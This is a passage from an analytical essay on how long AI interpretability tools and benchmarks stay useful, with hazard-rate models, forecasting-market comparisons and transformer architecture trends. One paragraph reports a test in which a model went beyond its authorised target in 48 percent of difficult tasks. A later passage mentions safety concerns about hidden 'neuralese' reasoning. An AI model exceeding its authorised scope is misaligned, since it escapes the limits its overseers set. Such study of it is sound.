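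Epoch already has a harder benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős*, for which Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. The benchmark requires a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, whereas Tier 4 asked for a short Python function that returned the answer. A new benchmark may therefore need new grading software as well as new questions, even if the general framework for running models and keeping logs can stay the same.

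Even after saturation, the old problems can still distinguish between smaller models or show how cheaply a model can reach a given score. But they can no longer measure progress among the strongest models, which was their original purpose.

### What still depends on the weights

The model is still a major part of an agent because every action the agent chooses comes from a model, and a tendency in the weights could appear in many different scaffolds. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. If both models had the same tools and instructions, the difference must lie in the weights.

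Scaffolds also change faster than architectures. A developer can rewrite a prompt or change a memory setting in an afternoon, while a new architecture usually requires expensive training. A finding about an agent's behavior in one scaffold may therefore become outdated sooner than a finding about the model inside it, which is a good reason to study the weights. Scaffold changes are less of a problem for transcript software, which works as long as the new scaffold keeps a log.

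Researchers can't always separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations compacted, so part of the Provider Adapter's advantage may come from the models having been trained with those features. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that companies' later training of their models can make them perform worse in open-source scaffolds. A researcher who tests only one combination of model and scaffold can't tell which is responsible for the result.

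Transcripts can help researchers apply tools that examine a model's internals to long tasks. Anyone who has the weights and the exact context at each step can rerun the model on the recorded text and recompute its activations. The log has to include hidden reasoning and, after a compaction, the summary the model received, because the final messages alone would give different activations.

In a model with Kimi K3's dimensions, storing one vector per layer at 16 bits per number takes 1.3 megabytes per token, so a run of 13 million tokens would need about 17 terabytes. A probe at a single layer needs far less storage because it can process each vector and discard it. But a probe that gave a false alarm on one token in 10,000 would give about 1,300 over the run.

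Causal tests are harder to scale. Changing an activation early in a project could affect hundreds of later actions, and to measure that effect, researchers have to let the agent keep running after each change. Repeating the Claude run a hundred times would generate 1.3 billion tokens. Researchers can reduce the computation by using the transcript to choose which points to test. In the Claude run, they could start with the eight compactions and patch the model's activations as it reads each summary, to test which details affect its next action.

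## How long a tool must last to repay its cost

A tool repays its cost if it does enough useful work before it becomes obsolete. A cheap tool can do this in a year or two, so whether it repays its cost hardly depends on the transformer lasting another decade. An expensive tool has to last a long time, or someone has to keep porting it as models change.

Suppose a tool yields a benefit B each year, and a funder discounts future benefits at a yearly rate r. If the tool works for exactly L years, it is worth

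$$V = \int_0^L B\,e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{B}{r}\left(1-e^{-rL}\right)$$

Funders rarely know L in advance, but they can estimate a hazard rate h, the yearly rate at which the target changes enough to make the tool useless unless someone ports it. If h is constant, the chance that the tool still works after t years is e^(−ht), and its average life is 1/h years. If nobody ever ports it, its expected value is

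$$V_{\text{unported}} = \int_0^\infty B\,e^{-(r+h)t}\,dt = \frac{B}{r+h}$$

The inputs from here on are illustrative. With B = 1 and r = 0.05, a cost of 2 equals two years of the tool's benefits.

| Cost of building the tool | Life needed, if known in advance | Highest hazard rate at which it pays | Average life at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 years | 0.95 | 1.1 years |
| 2 | 2.1 years | 0.45 | 2.2 years |
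| 5 | 5.8 years | 0.15 | 6.7 years |
| 10 | 13.9 years | 0.05 | 20 years |

The cheapest tool in the table repays its cost even if its target changes almost every year. The most expensive one does so only if its target changes no more than about once every twenty years, partly because discounting reduces the later benefits.

### The value of porting

If someone ports the tool after every change, at a cost of K each time, the benefit never stops and porting costs hK a year on average:

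$$V_{\text{ported}} = \frac{B - hK}{r}$$

| Hazard rate | Never ported | Always ported, K = 1 | Never ported, three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 18 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 10 | 1.5 |

A tool whose target changes every two years is worth 10 if someone ports it, compared with 6.7 for a tool that nobody ports and whose target changes every ten years. On these numbers, a funder would gain more by paying for maintenance than by choosing a more stable target.

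Porting pays when

$$K < \frac{B}{r+h}$$

The right-hand side is the tool's expected benefit between one change and the next. At a hazard rate of h = 0.5, a port is worth up to 1.8 years of benefit. If the target changes more often, each port provides less benefit before the next change, and at K = 1 porting stops being worthwhile once h reaches 0.95.

The last column is for funders who care only about the next three years, perhaps because their grant ends then or because they expect AI to have changed research completely by that time. The formula becomes

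$$V_{\text{unported}}(T) = \frac{B}{r+h}\left(1-e^{-(r+h)T}\right)$$

Cutting the hazard rate from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the unported tool 3.7 times as valuable without a time limit, but only 1.6 times as valuable with a three-year limit. Stationarity therefore matters less to someone with a short horizon, including someone who expects very powerful AI soon.

A short horizon also makes porting less worthwhile. At a hazard rate of 0.5 and K = 1, porting after every change over three years gives a value of 1.4, slightly less than never porting, because a port in the final months returns less than the effort it takes. The best policy is to port only while at least 1.5 years remain, which gives a value of 1.7.

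### Who pays for the port

Suppose n research groups each gain b a year from the same library. One group would port it alone only if K were below b/(r+h), but the port is worthwhile for the groups together if K is below n times that limit. Many ports are therefore worthwhile for a field even though no single group would undertake them.

TransformerLens is an example of a tool with a low cost per user. Meyer asked for $30,000, and more than 500 public repositories relied on the library, so the cost is at most $60 per repository, perhaps an hour or two of a researcher's time. Many of those repositories are probably inactive, but even if only one in ten is in use, the cost is $600 each, still much less than the cost of adapting separately to every new model.

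The formulas also assume that each change makes the tool completely useless, which is often too pessimistic. If each change removes only a fraction δ of the tool's remaining value, an unported tool is worth

$$\frac{B}{r+\delta h}$$

A tool that loses a fifth of its value every two years is worth 6.7, the same as one that fails completely after ten years on average. Activation patching on mixture-of-experts models is closer to the gradual loss, since the method still works but its results are harder to interpret.

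### What nine years of transformers imply

Under the broad definition, no other architecture replaced the transformer at the top in the 9.3 years between June 2017 and October 2026. If the hazard rate of replacement had been constant, the chance of this would have been

$$e^{-9.3h}$$

This falls below 5 percent when h is above 0.32. So the record is evidence against a typical architecture lifetime of less than three years, but it isn't enough to distinguish a hazard rate of 0.2 from one of 0.02.

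A rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993 gives a more specific estimate. Gott assumed that an observer who meets something at a random moment in its life is equally likely to be at any point in that life. If the thing is T years old, its chance of lasting at least x more years is

$$P(\text{at least } x \text{ more years}) = \frac{T}{T+x}$$

For the transformer, with T = 9.3, the rule gives a 76 percent chance of lasting three more years and a 48 percent chance of lasting ten more. The middle 95 percent of the distribution runs from about three months to more than 360 years, which shows how little information the rule uses.

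Gott's rule also implies a hazard rate of 1/(T + x). For the transformer, this is about 0.11 now and falls as the architecture ages. The illustrative value of 0.1 is therefore a reasonable guess for the architecture if age is the only evidence.

However, the rule depends heavily on the start date, and people chose June 2017 because they already knew that the transformer had succeeded. Nobody applies Gott's rule to the architectures of 2017 that disappeared. Other dates are just as defensible for a particular tool:

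| What has to last | Start | Age in October 2026 | Chance of three more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer, broadly defined | June 2017 | 9.3 years | 76% |
| The plain additive residual stream in GPT-style models | 2019 | About 7.6 years | 72% |
| The current design of TransformerLens | April 2026 | 0.5 years | 14% |

The rule also assumes that the question is asked at a random moment, but people are asking about the transformer's future while large companies are paying researchers to improve on it. The loose definition of "transformer" makes the rule even harder to apply, because the transformer's run has already ended for the leading open-weight models under the strict definition and might never end under the broad one.

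### The architecture's hazard and the tool's

Even a perfect estimate for the architecture would not be an estimate for a tool. If independent causes can each make a tool useless, their hazard rates add up:

$$h_{\text{tool}} = h_{\text{architecture}} + h_{\text{other}}$$

The other causes can be much more frequent. The first design of TransformerLens lasted about four years, which suggests a rate of 0.25 per year, although a single event is compatible with rates from about 0.01 to 1.4. FrontierMath Tier 4 was saturated 14 months after launch, a rate of about 0.9. For a tool tied to whichever model leads Epoch AI's index, a median lead of seven weeks implies a rate of about 5.

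Suppose the architecture has a hazard rate of 0.1. A funder can then ask how much a tool would gain if the transformer were certain to last forever:

| Tool | Other hazards | Value now | Value if the architecture never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method that depends only on the architecture | 0 | 6.7 | 20 |
| A library that also depends on code layout | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| An SAE for a model that its developer replaces twice a year | 2 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

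If each tool lasted forever, the method would be worth three times as much, the library a third more, and the SAE only about 5 percent more. The argument from continuity is therefore strongest for methods such as the logit lens, which often cost little to build, and weakest for trained components, which can cost a lot.

For the SAE, making repairs easier matters far more than having an architecture that never changes. If each update uses up a tenth of a year's benefit, an SAE that someone keeps up to date is worth about 16 times a year's benefit. The repair of the Mistral SAE suggests that the training part of an update's effort (K) can be small, but checking the old labels could take much more work.

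### The bet that ends in January 2027

Forecasts can use evidence that Gott's rule ignores. The best-known such forecast is a bet between Jonathan Frankle, a Harvard professor when they made it, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Hugging Face. Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, according to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market based on the bet.

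Rush had been impressed by S4, an early state-space model. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded that their core structure had not changed in any important way. Even so, he told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that he expected to lose the bet. He thought teams that train very large models would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed, because they have to plan years ahead. He had taken his side because he was optimistic that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new.

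Metaculus, a site that combines people's forecasts, has a similar question about language benchmarks, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), by the users will_aldred and elifland. Barnett's older Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*, was about December 2025. Two Manifold markets cover later dates. *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* is about whether that model will be transformer-like, as judged by the question's creator. *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* also covers images and time series.

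These forecasts are easier to compare as hazard rates. If p is the probability that transformers last until the deadline, the constant rate that matches it is

$$h = \frac{-\ln p}{\text{years until the deadline}}$$

| Forecast | Date of forecast | Chance that transformers last | Implied hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett, to December 2025 | October 2024 | 85% | 0.14 |
| will_aldred and elifland, to January 2027 | October 2024 | 72% | 0.15 |
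| Same question, Metaculus | February 2025 | 90% | 0.06 |
| Same question, Metaculus | November 2025 | 98% | 0.02 |
| The Rush–Frankle bet, Manifold | August 2025 | 56% | 0.42 |
| Same bet, Manifold | April 2026 | 64% | 0.64 |
| Best model at the end of 2027, Manifold | October 2025 | 63% | 0.21 |
| Dominance until 2028, Manifold | April 2026 | 85% | 0.10 |

In October 2024, the probabilities on the two Metaculus questions differed by 13 points but implied almost the same hazard rate, because one question ran a year longer. Manifold's probability for the bet rose between August 2025 and April 2026, but so did the implied hazard rate, because less time remained.

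### Why Metaculus and Manifold disagree

A rate of 0.64 a year would give the transformer a nearly even chance of losing its position within twelve months. Manifold's traders are unlikely to have expected this, especially as Metaculus forecasters had put the rate at 0.02 five months earlier.

The headline question on Metaculus is about "transformer models", and the one on Manifold is about "a Transformer-like model". Manifold's wording is looser and should produce the higher probability, so the wording doesn't explain the gap. Uncertainty about what counts as transformer-like probably matters more. One Manifold trader asked whether hybrids such as Jamba would count. Another asked about mixture-of-experts models and complained that the bet's page gave no details. A trader who had spoken to Rush reported that mixture-of-experts models count as long as the experts are transformers, but nobody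 reported an answer about hybrids. When Potts asked about diffusion models in 2022, Rush said he would have to talk to Frankle.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose traders think the transformer has a 98 percent chance of winning if hybrids count and a 20 percent chance if they don't. A price of 64 percent then means that they give the broader reading a probability of w, where

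$$0.98\,w + 0.20\,(1-w) = 0.64, \qquad w \approx 0.56$$

So traders could agree with Metaculus about the technology and still disagree about how the bet will end.

Other Manifold markets show how far the rules can differ. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counts any architecture still recognisable as a modified transformer, and resolves close calls in the transformer's favour. It stood at 97 percent in December 2025, but had less than three weeks left to run. *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* counts a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components as a change, but excludes anything like mixture-of-experts. In April 2026, traders put the chance of a yes by the end of the year at 27 percent. A yes also requires the model to be significantly better than earlier ones in some respect, so 27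 percent isn't simply the chance that someone builds such a hybrid.

A hybrid could therefore count as continuity in one market and as change in the other. The second rule is closer to the event that matters for a tool that reads attention weights, but neither rule is much use for a probe.

The small number of participants may explain part of the gap. The November Metaculus figure came from 19 forecasters, and the April Manifold price from 129 traders using play money. The two markets about 2027 had only ten and six traders. A trader who believed the probability was 98 percent could have bought at 64 percent and gained more than half the stake by January, but play money weakens the incentive to do so. All these figures predate the September 2026 reports about GPT-6 Astra's looped layers.

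### What holds the transformer in place

Rush described a feedback loop to Potts. Transformers work, so companies build chips to run them, which makes transformers cheaper to scale and alternatives harder to explore. The computer scientist Sara Hooker named a wider version of this problem in her 2020 paper, "The Hardware Lottery". She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better.

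Companies also have reason to be cautious about changing their largest models, according to Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), which draws on a podcast interview with Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper. A change that helps a small model may not help a very large one, and changes that work separately may not work together. A company can afford few training runs at full size, so it often can't tell which change helped.

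Companies may also have better uses for their researchers' time than developing new architectures. One trader in Manifold's market on the bet stopped betting against the transformer because he expected laboratories to concentrate on reinforcement learning instead. The news outlet Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling up current models will stop working soon. As long as scaling works, companies have less reason to take a risk on something else.

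But this lock-in is weaker than it appears, because AI chips are best at multiplying large matrices, and linear-attention layers can use matrix multiplication too. Hybrid models have spread on the same chips as ordinary transformers. So the hardware seems to favor the continued use of a large family of designs, while a tool that needs softmax attention depends on a much smaller one.

### What could replace it

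The most obvious reason to change the architecture is the amount of computation it requires. Full softmax attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof that no algorithm can avoid this growth unless a major conjecture in complexity theory is wrong. The proof doesn't cover recurrent layers, so a developer can reduce the computation by replacing some attention layers with recurrent ones, as hybrids do.

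Another complaint is that attention lets a model look back at earlier text but doesn't give it a memory that it keeps up to date. According to Huxiu, the Google DeepMind paper "The Topological Trouble With Transformers" makes this case with examples that include models contradicting themselves in a number-guessing game, or first reading "bank" as a riverbank and later treating it as a financial institution. These failures are reasons to want a different architecture, but they don't show that anyone has one that works better at full scale.

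In June 2026, Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said Shazeer would lead the company's architecture research, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. Huxiu takes the move as a sign that one of the transformer's inventors has begun to look for what comes after it.

Shazeer's move to OpenAI is weaker evidence that the transformer will be replaced than it may seem. Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that he left Google shortly after telling one of his teams that the company had cut the team's computing allocation in favour of another project, so he may have moved mainly for the computing power. His record, which includes early work on mixture-of-experts, suggests modifying the transformer as much as replacing it. Still, OpenAI has now put a prominent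 researcher in charge of architecture, which should raise the estimated hazard rate a little.

OpenAI may already have made one such change in Astra. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes how a press report that the model used a new architecture alarmed safety researchers. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treats the details as rumours. A looped transformer would easily count as a transformer in most of the forecasts above, but tools that use hooks would need some porting. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, one reason looping hasn't replaced written reasoning altogether is that models learn to reason partly from human text, and developers can't yet train them to do without it.

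### When AI does the research

AI systems could increase the hazard rate by designing new architectures. AI Central's *Self-Improvement* reports that ASI-ARCH, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ran 1,773 experiments without human direction and found 105 linear-attention designs that led in controlled tests. The experiments took 20,000 GPU-hours in total, or about 11 each, a tiny amount compared with training a leading model. ASI-ARCH makes candidates cheaper to find, but someone still has to pay to test them at full size, the step Rush expected to slow everyone down.

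Developers can also change parts of an existing model with less training than a new one would need. Researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and the Allen Institute for AI converted models that read word pieces into models that read individual bytes. According to AI Central, this took 49.1 billion tokens of extra training, less than 1 percent of a typical training budget. Tools that store results by token would need new labels after such a conversion, even if every attention layer stayed the same. When conversion takes so little training, the high cost of training a new model gives developers much less reason to keep the existing design.

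But AI also lowers porting costs. Contributors now write adapters with its help, and a larger example comes from ordinary software. In October 2026, Theo Browne of Ping Labs published a Rust port of the TypeScript 7 compiler written by Claude Opus 5.5. According to AI Central, the working version took two weeks and cost about $24,000. An earlier attempt with OpenAI's Codex had cost more than $420,000 and reached only about 84 percent compatibility.

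Browne never read the 1.3 million lines of code, but he could rely on 181,711 tests, all of which the new version passes. Research tools seldom have such extensive tests. A contributor can check that a ported library gives the same output scores as the original model, but no test suite can confirm that an SAE's labels still apply on a new checkpoint. AI will therefore probably reduce the work of porting libraries faster than the work of porting trained components.

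The value of a maintained tool depends on hK, the hazard rate times the porting cost. If AI doubles the hazard rate from 0.5 to 1 and halves the porting cost from 1 to 0.5, a ported tool is still worth 10, but the value of an unported one falls from 1.8 to less than 1. Faster research could therefore leave well-maintained tools as valuable as before while making unmaintained ones much less valuable.

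### Influenza surveillance

Influenza viruses change constantly, yet governments have paid to monitor them for decades. Laboratories around the world collect samples and compare new strains with old ones. Twice a year, the World Health Organization uses the results to recommend which strains the next vaccines should protect against. The monitoring network remains useful even though each recommendation loses much of its value by the next season.

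Shared infrastructure can therefore be worthwhile even when its target keeps changing. The influenza surveillance network's budget includes the cost of updating, and updating is most of what the public gets for its money, because the world would need far less surveillance if influenza stopped changing.

The earlier formulas show when this arrangement pays. The ability to update a tool is worth the difference between its ported and unported values:

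$$V_{\text{ported}} - V_{\text{unported}} = \frac{h}{r}\left(\frac{B}{r+h}-K\right)$$

This value is zero for a target that never changes. With K = 1, it rises to about 12 when the target changes roughly every six years, then falls back to zero when the target changes almost every year. With K = 0.1, it peaks when the target changes every year and a half. A way to update with a low K is therefore most valuable for a target that changes often.

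Laboratories can update influenza surveillance with little work because much about the virus stays the same. They can sequence a new strain with much the same equipment and methods as the last one. Continuity in the transformer can help in the same way, as it does when TransformerLens contributors start a new adapter from the one for Llama. Changes to the architecture can still make a port necessary, but continuity reduces the work involved.

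The comparison is less encouraging on funding and access. Influenza surveillance has long-term public funding, whereas Meyer had to ask for a few months' support at a time. Surveillance laboratories can collect samples of the current virus, but outside researchers can't get the weights of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. An updating service that reads either model's activations would have to run at the company that developed it or with that company's permission.
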